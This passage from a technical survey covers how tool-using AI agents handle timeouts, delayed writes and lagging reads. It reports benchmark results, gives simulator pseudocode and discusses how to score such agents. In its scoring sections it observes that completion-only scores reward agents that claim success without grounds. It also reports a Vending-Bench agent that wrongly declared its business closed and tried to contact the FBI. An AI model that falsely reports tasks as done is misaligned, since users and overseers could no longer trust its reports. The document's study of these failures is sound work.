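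How much a check helps depends on what the read guarantees. Li looked at 947 cases where a write had taken effect, the reply hadn't arrived, and the agent checked before deciding whether to repeat it. With strongly consistent reads, 0.8 percent ended in a duplicate. With lagging reads, 13.4 percent did. (The 947 cases must include more than the frontier models' timeouts, which would number only about 400, so the 13.4 percent doesn't contradict their 0.5 percent rate.)

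When Li removed the statements about lag and consistency from the tool descriptions, the duplicate rate rose from 22 to 34 percent across 216 matched episodes.

Agents did better still when they had no way to check. For writes that aren't safe to repeat, across the faults in which the write did take effect, Li reports these rates:

| How the agent could check | Episodes with a duplicate | What frontier agents usually did |
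|---|---|---|
| Strongly consistent read | 28% | Checked (96%) |
| Lagging read | 31% | Checked (89%) |
| No read at all | 13% | Asked the operator (87%) |

The first row includes late commits, where even an accurate read finds nothing, which is why it may look odd next to the 0.8 percent above. An agent with a read path tended to trust the empty result and try again, while an agent without one asked someone who knew, because it had no result to rely on.

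The advantage therefore comes from LIMBO's unusually good operator, whose answers are always true and arrive after 15 minutes, long after a request delayed by 90 seconds has taken effect. A real colleague might check the same lagging Sent folder and give the same wrong answer. The result also rests on a single social platform, the only service in LIMBO where the agent can't list what it has written. The lesson is that an agent should treat an empty read as inconclusive when a request may still be running, not that developers should remove read paths.

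### How long to wait

Since waiting works when the delay has a limit, Li measured how long an agent would need to wait. The harness intercepted any repeat of a write whose outcome was unknown. It waited until a set time after the original request, plus the documented read lag, and then checked for the original write. It let the repeat through only if it found nothing.

With the delay fixed at 90 seconds, exactly-once success, meaning that every required write happened and none happened too often, rose only from 38 percent with no added wait to 43 percent with a 60-second wait, but reached 99 percent with a 120-second wait. Episodes with the 120-second wait took 3.8 simulated minutes, compared with 2.9 for agents working without the policy. The added time is small, but keeping it small depends on knowing that two minutes is enough.

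Li then drew the delays from a log-uniform distribution between 40 seconds and two hours. In such a distribution, equal ratios are equally likely, so a delay is as likely to fall between one and two minutes as between 30 and 60. The chance that it is over within *D* seconds is

P(delay ≤ *D*) = ln(*D* / 40) / ln(7,200 / 40) = ln(*D* / 40) / ln(180)

For a five-minute wait, this is ln(7.5) / ln(180) = 2.01 / 5.19, or about 39 percent. For a one-hour wait, it is about 87 percent.

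| Added wait | Chance that the delay is over | Share of Li's drawn delays that were over | Exactly-once success | Average episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 36% | 2.8 minutes |
| 1 minute | 8% | 12% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 50% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 60% | 62% | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| 1 hour | 87% | 82% | 84% | 49.9 minutes |

The second and third columns differ because Li drew few delays. The tasks had only 34 or 35 writes where a fault could occur, and every model faced the same delays. The shares in the third column match 4, 17, 21 and 28 out of 34. With so few draws, chance would typically move the five-minute figure by about 8 percentage points, so a gap of 11 points isn't surprising.

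Some episodes succeed without any waiting, since the write may accept an idempotency key or the agent may decide not to try again, so the success rate was higher than the share of delays that had ended. If an episode always succeeded when the wait was long enough and otherwise succeeded 36 percent of the time, the rate with no added wait, the expected success rates would be 44, 68, 76 and 89 percent, slightly above the rates Li observed. With more draws, the five-minute wait would probably look worse and the one-hour wait a little better.

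A wait of two hours would cover every delay in this distribution, but few users would accept that for one email. Real services may have no firm limit on delays. Under the same random delays, agents with keys on every write succeeded 92 percent of the time and took 0.9 minutes per episode. When the harness also attached missing keys, success rose to 94 percent.

### Checking before every retry

Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper that checks before it retries a tool call. After an unclear response, the wrapper waits briefly and runs a task-specific check that returns true, false or unknown. It retries at most once, and only if the check returns false. It sends an idempotency key with each attempt.

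They used two tasks in a simulated environment. In one, the agent creates a customer record, activates it and sends exactly one welcome message. In the other, it records an invoice. At the low, medium and high fault levels, the chance of a timeout after the request went out was 5, 20 and 35 percent, and the chance of a delayed read was 5, 15 and 25 percent. The environment also produced partial writes and conflicts. A single Gemini Flash-Lite model did 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method, or 300 in total:

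| Task and fault level | Duplicates, retry only | Duplicates, wrapper | *p* | Success, retry only | Success, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 0.050 | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 0.062 | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 0.016 | 96% | 96% |
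| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 | 96% | 100% |

Mansoor and colleagues describe the reduction in duplicates as significant in all settings, but two of the six *p*-values are just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Duplicates fell in every setting, and the effect is large.

The comparison favors the wrapper because the other method's instructions told the model to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Li's frontier models checked before retrying even without a wrapper. In LIMBO's late-commit episodes with the fixed delay, a policy similar to the wrapper, with no added wait, succeeded 38 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for agents without the policy.

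The wrapper still produced duplicates in a fifth of runs at the high fault level. The key may be a weakness. Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a rounded timestamp. If the harness recomputed the key for a retry that fell into the next time interval, the key would change and the service would treat the retry as new. Two identical actions that the user intended could also get the same key if they came close together.

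The success rate on the customer task reached 100 percent despite these duplicates. The printed success condition checks the customer's status and activation time, but not the number of messages.

A smaller experiment, with its own settings, compared three versions on the customer task. Retrying without checking succeeded in about 58 percent of runs and produced duplicates in 42 percent. Checking first and retrying only if necessary succeeded in 72 percent and produced duplicates in 28 percent. Checking without ever retrying succeeded in 80 percent and produced duplicates in 20 percent. Most of the benefit thus came from the check, and the retry may have done harm, although Mansoor and colleagues treat the last two versions as comparable.

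### The invoice email

The invoice agent has the hardest combination in LIMBO, a write without a key and a search that lags by 120 seconds. The number of emails the accountant receives depends on the agent's next step and on what happened to the first request:

| The agent's next step | Never sent | Sent, reply lost | Goes out 90 seconds after the timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again at once | 1 | 2 | 2 |
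| Search after two minutes, send again if nothing appears | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Search after four minutes, send again if nothing appears | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Report that the outcome is uncertain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Send again with the original key, if the tool accepted one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four-minute search works only because the delay is 90 seconds, which the agent cannot know. With a longer delay, it would fail just as the two-minute search does.

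The agent can still estimate the risk that a second attempt will produce a duplicate. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the message never went out, a 40 percent chance that it went out at once, and a 10 percent chance that the request is still in progress, with a delay like those in LIMBO. An empty search after ten seconds leaves the risk at 50 percent. An empty search after two minutes rules out a message that went out at once, so the risk falls to 10 / (50 + 10), or about 17 percent. If the search is still empty, the risk is about 11 percent after seven minutes and 3 percent after 62 minutes.

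The acceptable risk of sending a duplicate depends on the email. A second copy of a download link is a minor nuisance, so trying again after a few minutes might be reasonable if the user hadn't asked for exactly one. Because the user did, the agent should wait as long as the task allows and search again. If it still finds nothing, it should tell the user that the email may or may not have gone out, so that someone can ask the accountant whether it arrived.

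## How to simulate delay in a training environment

An environment can make an agent wait ten minutes for an export without running for ten minutes. It keeps simulated time on a virtual clock, which it moves forward as needed. Most of the work is keeping everything else consistent with that clock, so that jobs finish, messages go out and search indexes update at the right times.

### What the simulator keeps

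Besides the clock, the simulator needs:

- a store with every version of every record and the time each version took effect
- a queue of effects that haven't happened yet, in order of time
- a note of how far behind each read path runs (a read path is one way of looking something up, such as a status request or a search)
- the effect ledger, for scoring

The playlist endpoint from Agent World Model accepts a request, makes the change and shows the result within one function. To simulate delay, a developer splits that function up, as in this pseudocode:

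```python
now = 0       # the virtual clock, in seconds
store = {}    # record -> list of (time, value), oldest first
queue = []    # future effects, earliest first
ledger = []   # hidden from the agent
lag = {"job_status": 0, "sent_search": 120}

def save(record, value):
    store[record].append((now, value))
    ledger.append((now, record, value))

def submit_export(month):                  # accept
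    check(month)                           # a bad request fails here
    job = new_id()
    save(job, "working")
    queue.add(time=now + delay("export"), record=job, value="completed")
    return {"job": job, "status": "working"}

def wait(seconds):
    end = now + seconds
    while queue and queue.first.time <= end:
        effect = queue.pop_first()
        now = effect.time
        save(effect.record, effect.value)  # take effect
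    now = end

def read(path, record):                    # become visible
    return newest_version(store[record], up_to=now - lag[path])

def status(job):
    return read("job_status", job)
```

The `wait` function jumps from one queued effect to the next, so simulating an hour with two effects takes no longer than simulating a second with two. For other calls, the environment runs the tool, moves the clock forward by the call's simulated duration, and then returns the answer.

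The store keeps old versions so that a lagging read can return one. A single delay value per read path is enough to simulate a search index that always runs two minutes behind. To imitate replicas, the simulator would record how up to date each copy is and pick a copy for each read. An invoice could then appear as "paid" on one read and "open" on the next.

When two effects happen at the same time, the simulator needs a rule for ordering them. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee market in which agents run six competing firms. It applies simultaneous actions in a random order fixed by a seed, so no firm has a systematic advantage and a rerun can use the same order.

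### The invoice task, second by second

In the run below, the export takes 240 seconds and the sent-mail search lags by 120 seconds. An ordinary call takes 5 seconds, and a call that times out takes 30. The mail service sends the message 5 seconds after it gets the request, but its reply gets lost.

| Clock | The agent's call | Hidden state | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start the export | The queue now holds "job 17 completes at 240" | Job 17, `working` |
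| 5 | Wait 120 seconds | No effect is due | The clock reads 125 |
| 125 | Check job 17 | No change | `working` |
| 130 | Wait 120 seconds | The file exists from 240 | The clock reads 250 |
| 250 | Check job 17 | No change | `completed`, with the link |
| 255 | Send the email | The message goes out at 260 | A timeout, at 285 |
| 285 | Search sent mail | The search shows the world as it was at 165 | No message |
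| 290 | Wait 120 seconds | No effect is due | The clock reads 410 |
| 410 | Search sent mail | The search shows the world as it was at 290 | One message, sent at 260 |

The agent can now report success, and the ledger contains one export and one email.

Suppose the agent sends the email again at 290 instead of waiting, and the second message goes out at 295. A search at 410 still finds only one message, because the duplicate won't appear until 415. The agent would then have good reason to believe it had sent only one email.

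The developer can turn the lost reply into a late commit by changing one number. If the message goes out at 345, 90 seconds after the request, searches won't show it until 465. The search at 410 will then be empty, and an agent that resends the message because of that will send a duplicate.

### Why the queue is part of the state

When an environment simulates delay, its state includes the queue of pending events as well as the database. In Agent World Model, by contrast, the database is the whole state. Consider two runs of the invoice task whose databases and transcripts are identical at time 290. In the first run, the email request vanished, while in the second, the message is in the queue and will go out at 345. If both agents wait 120 seconds, only the second run's database gains a message.

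Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, which mathematicians call the Markov property. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) points out that delay breaks this assumption for what the agent observes. The standard repair is to add the pending actions to the state. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) defines this augmented state for actions that take effect *m* steps late. In slightly simpler notation, it is

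xₜ = (sₜ, aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …, aₜ₋ₘ)

Here sₜ is the ordinary state and the rest is the list of pending actions. At each step the environment carries out the oldest action, aₜ₋ₘ, and adds the agent's new action to the list. The immediate reward depends on sₜ and aₜ₋ₘ, so the new action doesn't affect it. Most training of tool-using agents avoids this problem by scoring the whole episode at once.

The same construction covers late observations. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the augmented state then consists of the last state the agent saw and every action it has taken since. When delays vary, *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) adds the age of the observation and the delay of the action to this state. Augmentation greatly increases the number of possible states, which is a problem for methods that list them all. With ten possible actions and a delay of five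 steps, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 times as many. A simulator avoids this problem because it only has to store the current queue.

In these models the agent knows its own pending actions, but a tool-using agent knows only which calls it has made. After a timeout, it can't tell whether the request is still in the queue, so it has to act on an estimate that should change as time passes without news. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) accordingly includes the number of steps since the last observation in the agent's state. The environment should put the current time in its replies, or at least provide a tool that returns it. Otherwise, the agent may be unable to work out how old its information is.

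Results can also arrive out of order. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) handles this by holding back a newer observation until the older ones have arrived. This restores the order but adds further delay. It is often unnecessary for job statuses, because a `working` message that arrives after `completed` can be ignored.

### Four ways to move the clock

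| How time passes | What the 240-second export requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In real time | 240 real seconds | Training is slow |
| One step per turn | A set number of turns, such as two | A quick lookup and a long calculation take equally long |
| A fixed cost per call, plus a wait tool | One call to `wait`, or 48 calls at 5 seconds each | Thinking takes no time |
| Continuously, including the model's thinking | Thinking, calls and waiting that add up to 240 seconds | The score depends on the speed of the hardware |

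*GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark based on a bomb-defusal video game, has a real-time mode and a turn-based mode. In the real-time mode, which is the default, the bomb's timer keeps running while the models write, so wordy agents lose time. In the turn-based mode, the game pauses while the models write and limits the number of steps instead.

AsyncTool measures delays in turns, which makes a test simple to build and repeat. But such a test can't show whether an agent has learned to wait 20 seconds for one service and ten minutes for another. Robotouille, an earlier planning benchmark, also has delayed steps, but Shi and colleagues note that its agents don't call functions.

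*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) advances simulated time by a fixed amount for each tool call. The agent runs a vending-machine business, and each tool takes 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours. Another tool skips to the next day. Goods arrive a few days after the agent orders them, and the agent gets an email when they are in stock. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, believed that an order had arrived before it had, and its attempts to restock the machine failed. This mistake eventually led the agent to declare the business closed and try to contact the FBI about the daily fee.

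In CoffeeBench, every command that interacts with the simulation takes 30 minutes of simulated time, even if it only reads. A firm has a ten-hour working day and so gets at most 20 commands, which means each check leaves one fewer for other work. An agent with nothing to do can stop for the day, and the environment wakes it if a message or an offer comes in.

### Gaia2 and the time spent thinking

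*ARE* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025) describes the best-known example of a continuous clock, in a platform for building simulated environments. Everything that happens in ARE is an event in a time-ordered queue. A scenario's designer can set an event for a fixed time or make it depend on another event, such as a friend's reply that arrives one minute after the agent's message. The clock runs in real time until the agent calls a wait tool, then jumps from event to event. The designer also chooses which events produce a notification, so the same scenario can be run with the agent either notified of a change or having to check for it.

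*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses the platform to build a benchmark that takes place on a simulated smartphone. It has 160 scenarios that test timing, all lasting five minutes or less. In one of them, the agent messages colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and orders one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. The agent has to act within a set window around the right moment.

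In Gaia2, an email can arrive while the agent is composing its next call, whereas in Vending-Bench the simulated world changes only when the agent acts. Sales and emails in Vending-Bench arrive in a batch each morning.

By default, Gaia2 pauses the clock while the model generates a response, measures how long that took and then adds it to the simulated time. More reasoning helped GPT-5 on ordinary multi-step tasks and hurt it on timed ones:

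| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Multi-step tasks passed | Timed tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Froger and colleagues then counted each action as one simulated second, however long the model thought. GPT-5's score at high effort rose from 0.0 to 34.4 percent on the timed tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent. Thinking time was clearly a large part of the problem for these 2025 models, but both still failed about two thirds or more of the tasks. Some scenarios also call for several actions at nearly the same moment, which is hard for a harness that makes one call at a time.

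Whether to count the model's thinking time depends on how long the delays are. Twenty seconds of thought can cause a task with a three-minute deadline to fail but hardly matters during a ten-minute export. Most of Gaia2's delayed events are other people's actions, such as answering a message, so it is less informative about job handles and lagging searches.

Another disadvantage of measured thinking time is that a training attempt could score badly just because its server was busy. ARE is deterministic for a given starting state and seed, but server response time is not. Meta's researchers left their real-time experiments out of the results because rate limits on commercial models made them impossible to reproduce. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which simulates a day in an office, objects more generally that measured latency ties a model's score to how the model is served. Its own clock depends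 only on the agent's calls.

One compromise is to advance the simulated clock by a fixed amount for each token of reasoning. At 50 tokens per simulated second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning take 40 simulated seconds on any hardware. *CoworkerBench* has an option of this kind but leaves it off when comparing models.

### Choosing the delays

The easiest choice is a fixed delay, but it can teach an agent the wrong habit. Suppose every export in training takes 240 seconds. One agent learns to wait that long, check once and continue whatever the result. Another learns to wait that long and then keep checking until the job has ended. The first check always finds a finished job, so both agents behave the same way and training can't favour the second habit, which would still work if an export took longer.

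Now suppose the delay varies log-uniformly between 60 and 960 seconds. Since 240 is four times 60 and 960 is four times 240, half of the exports take longer than 240 seconds. The agent that checks only once fails on those.

The developer also has to decide whether attempts at the same task share a delay. Take a group of 16 attempts, eight by each habit, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure and weighted as in Agent World Model:

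| Delays within the group | Weight for checking once | Weight for checking until done |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, 240 seconds or less | 0 | 0 |
| Shared, more than 240 seconds | −1 | +1 |
| Separate, if four of the eight one-check attempts get short delays | +0.58 for the lucky four, −1.73 for the others | +0.58 |

On average, both arrangements push the model about equally towards checking until the job is done. With separate delays, though, the training algorithm also rewards four attempts that succeeded by luck. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes a related problem with unrepeatable tool replies, where the same action in the same situation can push the model in opposite directions and destabilize training. Sharing the delay within a group avoids much of that noise, but half the groups in this example then provide no training signal about checking.

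The simulator should derive each delay from a seed and the particular operation, such as "first export in this task". If it took delays from one running sequence of random numbers, an extra call could change every later delay. During training, a task should get a new seed each time it comes up, or the model may memorize its delays. For evaluation, the seeds should stay fixed, as Li keeps them in LIMBO.

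Independent random delays are still rather artificial. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* distinguishes them from delays that depend on the state and delays that depend on the previous delay. Both dependent kinds occur in business software. An export of 40,000 invoices takes longer than one of 400, so an agent can learn to base its first wait on the size of the job. When a service is overloaded, one slow job is a sign that the next will be slow too.

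A heavy-tailed distribution like LIMBO's, in which a few delays are very long, adds cases that an agent can't wait out. If every delay in training were under 16 minutes, an agent could learn that waiting 16 minutes is always enough. Some jobs should run longer than the time available, so that the agent also practises reporting them as unfinished.

Tool descriptions should also vary, with some stating the delay, some giving only an upper limit, and some leaving it out. Any information they give about the delay should be accurate. LIMBO's description of the sent-mail search gives two minutes as the longest a message can take to appear, using the words "up to", but the simulated lag is always exactly two minutes. This is harmless in a benchmark, but in training it could teach an agent that "up to" means "exactly".

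The environment should also include some tools that return results immediately. An agent trained only with slow tools may learn to wait after every write, which carries no penalty when the clock is simulated. LIMBO limits a single wait to 15 minutes, but an agent can call the wait tool again. A task deadline or a small reward penalty for elapsed time discourages unnecessary waiting. To check whether the agent's behavior generalizes, a developer can test it on delays well outside the training range, such as 5 seconds and two hours.

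### Adding delay to an existing environment

A developer doesn't have to start from nothing. In Agent World Model, the agent reaches the database only through MCP tools. A wrapper can sit between the agent and those tools and leave their code alone. Li uses a similar arrangement to connect LIMBO to commercial harnesses. For each call, the wrapper can do one of the following:

- **Delay a write.** It puts the call in the queue, returns a job handle, and runs the original endpoint when the time comes. It first tries the call on a throwaway copy of the database, so that an invalid request fails immediately.
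- **Lose a reply.** It runs the endpoint at once, discards the answer and returns a timeout.
- **Commit late.** It returns a timeout and runs the endpoint afterwards.
- **Serve a stale read.** It copies the database after every write and labels the copy with the virtual time. It then runs the read on the newest copy that the lag allows.

These databases are small enough to copy whole. Wang and colleagues report an average of 18.5 tables and about 129 sample records per environment.

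Some of the surrounding software has to change too. Agent World Model's training code ends an attempt when a tool server times out, so the wrapper must return simulated timeouts as ordinary tool results. Any endpoint that timestamps records with the computer's time must use the virtual time instead. The agent needs tools for waiting and for checking jobs, and the export tool's description must specify that the tool returns a handle. The final database check should run only after the queue is empty, as the next section discusses.

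A request can become invalid after the wrapper accepts it but before it runs, for example if someone deletes the customer it refers to. The job should then end as `failed`, as it would in a real service.

### When a language model imitates the tools

Environments without code, where a language model imitates the tools, need a different approach. *ToolVerse* (2026) lists inconsistency and poor handling of lasting state among the weaknesses of such tools, and delay makes both worse. In *PhGPO* (2026), for example, the model receives only a shortened history of recent calls. Once the call that started an export drops out of that history, the model can't reliably determine whether the job exists.

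When a model imitates the tools, a method for keeping its replies consistent may interfere with polling. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* stores earlier calls and their replies so that the imitating model can answer a repeated call the same way. Developers want this for most tools, but an agent polling job 17 sends the same call each time, and the answer must eventually change. A model that looks up its last reply could keep answering `working` forever.

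Ordinary code should therefore maintain the clock, the queue and the record versions, even if a language model writes the replies. *Gecko* (2026) partly does this by giving the model that imitates the tools an explicit description of the current task state with every call. For delayed tools, that description should contain only what the read path can show at that moment. If it included an email that was sent even though the call timed out, the model might show the email in a search result two minutes too soon.

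### Testing the simulator

A faulty simulator can teach bad habits without ever crashing. If new records appear in a search a little too early, for instance, the agent learns to trust searches that it should doubt. Li checks LIMBO with 31 automated tests that use scripted agents. The tests below draw partly on those and partly on the design above:

| Test | Fault it would catch |
|---|---|
| Run the same calls twice with the same seed and compare everything | Use of the real clock or of random numbers without a seed |
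| Replace one wait of 240 seconds with 240 waits of one second | Effects that the simulator skips or applies late |
| Read a record one second before and one second after its lag ends | A write that becomes visible too early or too late |
| Compare a timeout after a write that happened with one after a write that didn't | Clues about the hidden outcome, such as a gap in the record numbers |
| Run scripted agents with known strategies | Faults that combine wrongly with retries or idempotency keys |

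For the last test, Li used three scripted agents. The first retries blindly and should produce duplicates only when the original write happens. The second checks before retrying and should fail only when the original write commits late. The third retries with the original idempotency key and should never produce a duplicate, provided every write accepts a key.

A developer who rebuilds an existing environment can check the new version against the original. *SCLATE* (2026) moved 50 Gaia2 scenarios to a simulator whose clock can both run continuously and jump ahead, then ran the same agent on the original environment and the new simulator. All scheduled events arrived in the same order and within two seconds of their planned times. The agent's pass-or-fail results differed between the two systems about as often as they differed between two runs on the same system.

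It also helps to log the times of events other than tool calls. The test environment in *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) separately records when the world changed, when the agent could see the change, when it chose an action and when the action arrived. With those times, a developer can distinguish an agent that missed a change from one that noticed it and acted too late.

### What delay costs

Simulated delay takes no real time, but it adds tool calls. The invoice run above took nine calls, while three would be enough if the tools answered at once. When Wang and colleagues tested their tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it needed 8.5 steps on average and exceeded the 20-step limit on 13.7 percent of tasks. Six more calls would use almost a third of that limit. A developer who adds delay would have to either raise the limit and pay for more tokens, or choose shorter tasks.

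The transcript gets longer too, so a model with a short context window is more likely to lose the job handle. Simulating long periods is also slow and expensive. A Vending-Bench run had up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten real hours. In CoffeeBench, 90 simulated days cost an average of $42 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $116 with GPT-6 Astra, counting only the firm under evaluation. Few developers could afford thousands of such episodes, so training on delay will probably rely on short tasks with one or two slow operations each.

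The harder problem is choosing realistic delays. Li describes LIMBO's heavy-tailed delays as a modelling choice and notes that the success rates depend on the shape of the distribution. Providers' documentation offers little basis for a more realistic distribution. A developer can use "typically two minutes" to centre the distribution, but can't tell from it how often a change takes an hour.

Developers who already run agents on live services could log how long each job takes and, with frequent checks, how soon each write shows up in each kind of read, then draw the simulator's delays from those logs. Until such logs are available, using a wide range of delays is safer than guessing one fixed value, because an agent trained on the wrong value may do worse than one that has learned to check whether a job has finished or a write has shown up.

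## How to score agents whose actions take effect later

Many benchmarks score an agent by the final state of its environment. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes the version in τ-bench, where a reference sequence of tool calls produces a target state and an attempt succeeds if it ends in an equivalent one. With delayed tools, the state at the moment of the agent's report can be misleading:

| What happened | State when the agent reports | Effects in the end |
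|---|---|---|
| The agent started the export correctly, and it is still running | No file | One export |
| The agent resent an email, and the original goes out a minute later | One message | Two messages |
| The agent charged a customer twice and refunded one charge | One charge in place | Two charges and a refund |
| The agent resent an email without checking, and the original had failed | One message | One message |

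A final-state check fails the agent whose export is still running and passes the other three. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes such checks because a blind retry can pass while an agent that stops safely fails.

Checking only the final state misses other mistakes too. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), 52 percent of GPT-5.4's runs with a nearly correct final state failed a fuller check, as did 48 percent of Claude 4.5 Opus's. The causes included unwanted side effects, wrong information and ignored instructions.

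### Settle first, then count

After the agent's report, the environment should keep the virtual clock running until nothing the agent started is still pending, and then read the effect ledger. It should wait only for effects that the agent caused. Otherwise, a simulated shop with a daily sales report would never finish, because the next report would always be pending.

For each required effect, Li counts how many times it happened during the episode, *x*, and how many copies remain at the end, *ℓ*. The task succeeds if *ℓ* reaches the required number and the agent hasn't damaged unrelated records. Exactly-once success also requires that *x* not exceed that number. If a customer who should be charged once is charged twice and one charge is refunded, *x* = 2 and *ℓ* = 1, so the task succeeds but doesn't count as an exactly-once success.

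For a task with a deadline, the scorer should check that the goal holds by the deadline and that it still holds after every request the service has already accepted takes effect. Zhu and colleagues require both in their recovery study, and they also check the states in between. If one pending request removes a customer's access and another restores it, the final count is right, but the customer is temporarily locked out.

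A low score may also mean that the agent couldn't do the task even without a fault. Sah and colleagues therefore run each task twice from the same seed, once with a lost reply and once without. Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5 percent of the ordinary runs and 39.0 percent of the faulty ones. In pairs where the ordinary run succeeded, the models recovered from the fault 46.7 percent of the time. A developer could measure the effect of delay the same way, by pairing each delayed episode with an immediate one.

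### Scoring across matched hidden worlds

Settling doesn't expose the lucky retry in the table's last row, because the retry leaves a correct ledger. To catch it, the environment has to test the same behaviour in a case where the original request succeeded.

In twelve tasks, *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two worlds in which the first call to an important operation returns the same status, such as "submitted" or "pending". The operation has taken effect in only one of them. An agent that retries without checking creates a duplicate in that world, and an agent that finishes without checking leaves the work undone in the other.

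With ordinary replies, fifteen open-weight models finished the task in 70 of 180 episodes. In the tests with ambiguous replies, they finished it in 67 of 180 episodes in the first world but only 14 of 180 in the second. Someone testing only in the first world might have concluded that ambiguous replies hardly matter. In 235 of the 310 episodes where the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent neither successfully checked the relevant state nor successfully retried.

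AGIBenchmark has no late commits, so checking before deciding works in both of its worlds. RetryBench (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) adds late commits. The model makes one decision after a timeout and a lookup that returns "not found". The benchmark then replays that decision in three worlds, where the original request has failed for good, is still running, or has succeeded but isn't visible yet.

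Under RetryBench's rule, a retry is justified if it meets at least one of two conditions:

AdmitRetry(*a*; *o*, *c*) = ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*): Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)

*a* is the proposed retry, *o* is what the agent has seen, *c* is the tool contract, and *W*(*o*, *c*) is the set of worlds consistent with both *o* and *c*. The left-hand condition holds if the retry uses the original idempotency key and the provider guarantees that this key still prevents the request from taking effect twice. The right-hand condition holds if the original request has ended without effect in every world in *W*(*o*, *c*). An ordinary search that returns no results is not enough to establish either condition.

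Liu and colleagues score three things separately: whether the retry was justified, how many effects exist after everything settles, and whether the agent completed the recovery. The results depend on the action and the world:

| Action | Justified? | Original failed for good | Original still running | Original succeeded, read is stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | Yes | 1 effect, complete | 1 effect, complete | 1 effect, complete |
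| Retry with no key or a different one | No | 1 effect, complete | 2 effects | 2 effects |
| Wait, or report the outcome as unresolved | Not a retry | 0 effects, unresolved | 1 effect, unresolved | 1 effect, unresolved |
| Stop and declare the task complete | Not a retry | 0 effects | 1 effect, complete | 1 effect, complete |

A retry without a valid key creates a duplicate in two of the three worlds. The bottom row shows that the completion score doesn't test whether the agent had grounds for its claim. An agent that always declares success gets the right result in two of the three worlds, while one that honestly reports uncertainty never counts as complete. Training on this score alone would favour unsupported claims of success.

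### How the wording of a key changes the decision

Liu and colleagues used these scores to test whether a misleading label could draw a model away from the right key. The prompt gave the original key and explained that only this key would prevent a duplicate. Some versions added a line with a second, useless key. GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions with each version:

| Description of the second key | Used the original key | Retried without justification | Left it unresolved | Duplicates in 120 replays |
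|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 | 22 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the original key all 40 times with every version.

Luna's results show why one score isn't enough. Neither the "alternative" nor the "unrelated" label led to duplicates, but Luna recovered safely 39 times with one and 22 times with the other. With the "candidate" label, 41 of the 120 replays ended with the right effect and a completed recovery, but 11 of those came from unjustified retries that happened to be harmless.

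The pattern held across three new phrasings of each kind. Luna used the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the phrasing included "recovery key" and in 113 of 120 when it was neutral. But "recovery key" arguably invites the model to use the key, so the difference isn't purely a matter of style.

The study is also narrow. It uses four software tasks and phrases that the researchers chose themselves, and the models ran with reasoning switched off. A single decision also doesn't predict a whole episode. In a supporting test, Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions, yet in LIMBO's longer episodes it produced duplicates in 65 percent of late commits. The two tests used different tasks and settings, but a model that declines to retry at one point may still retry later.

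In a second experiment, which changed the order of the options, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first. A training environment should therefore vary both the wording and the order, or the agent may learn to respond to them instead of to the contract.

### When an unprotected retry pays

RetryBench's rule ignores the stakes, but a training reward usually has to put a price on mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the original request did nothing and never will. Let *V* be the value of completing the task and *C* the cost of a duplicate. If the original did nothing, a retry gains *V*. Otherwise the task gets done anyway, and the retry only adds a duplicate. Compared with leaving things alone, an unprotected retry is worth

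*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*

It pays when *pV* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*V* + *C*).

Suppose RetryBench's three worlds are equally likely, so *p* is one third, and *V* and *C* both equal 1. The expected value of retrying is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the agent should not retry. Retrying makes sense only if the value of completion, *V*, is more than twice the harm from a duplicate, *C*.

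If the harm from a duplicate is a tenth of the benefit of completion, a retry is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 9 percent. If the harm is ten times the benefit, *p* has to exceed 91 percent. In the invoice example with a 10 percent chance of a late commit, the risk of a duplicate was 17 percent when a search after two minutes found nothing. A retry is then worthwhile unless the harm from a second email is more than five times the benefit of the first.

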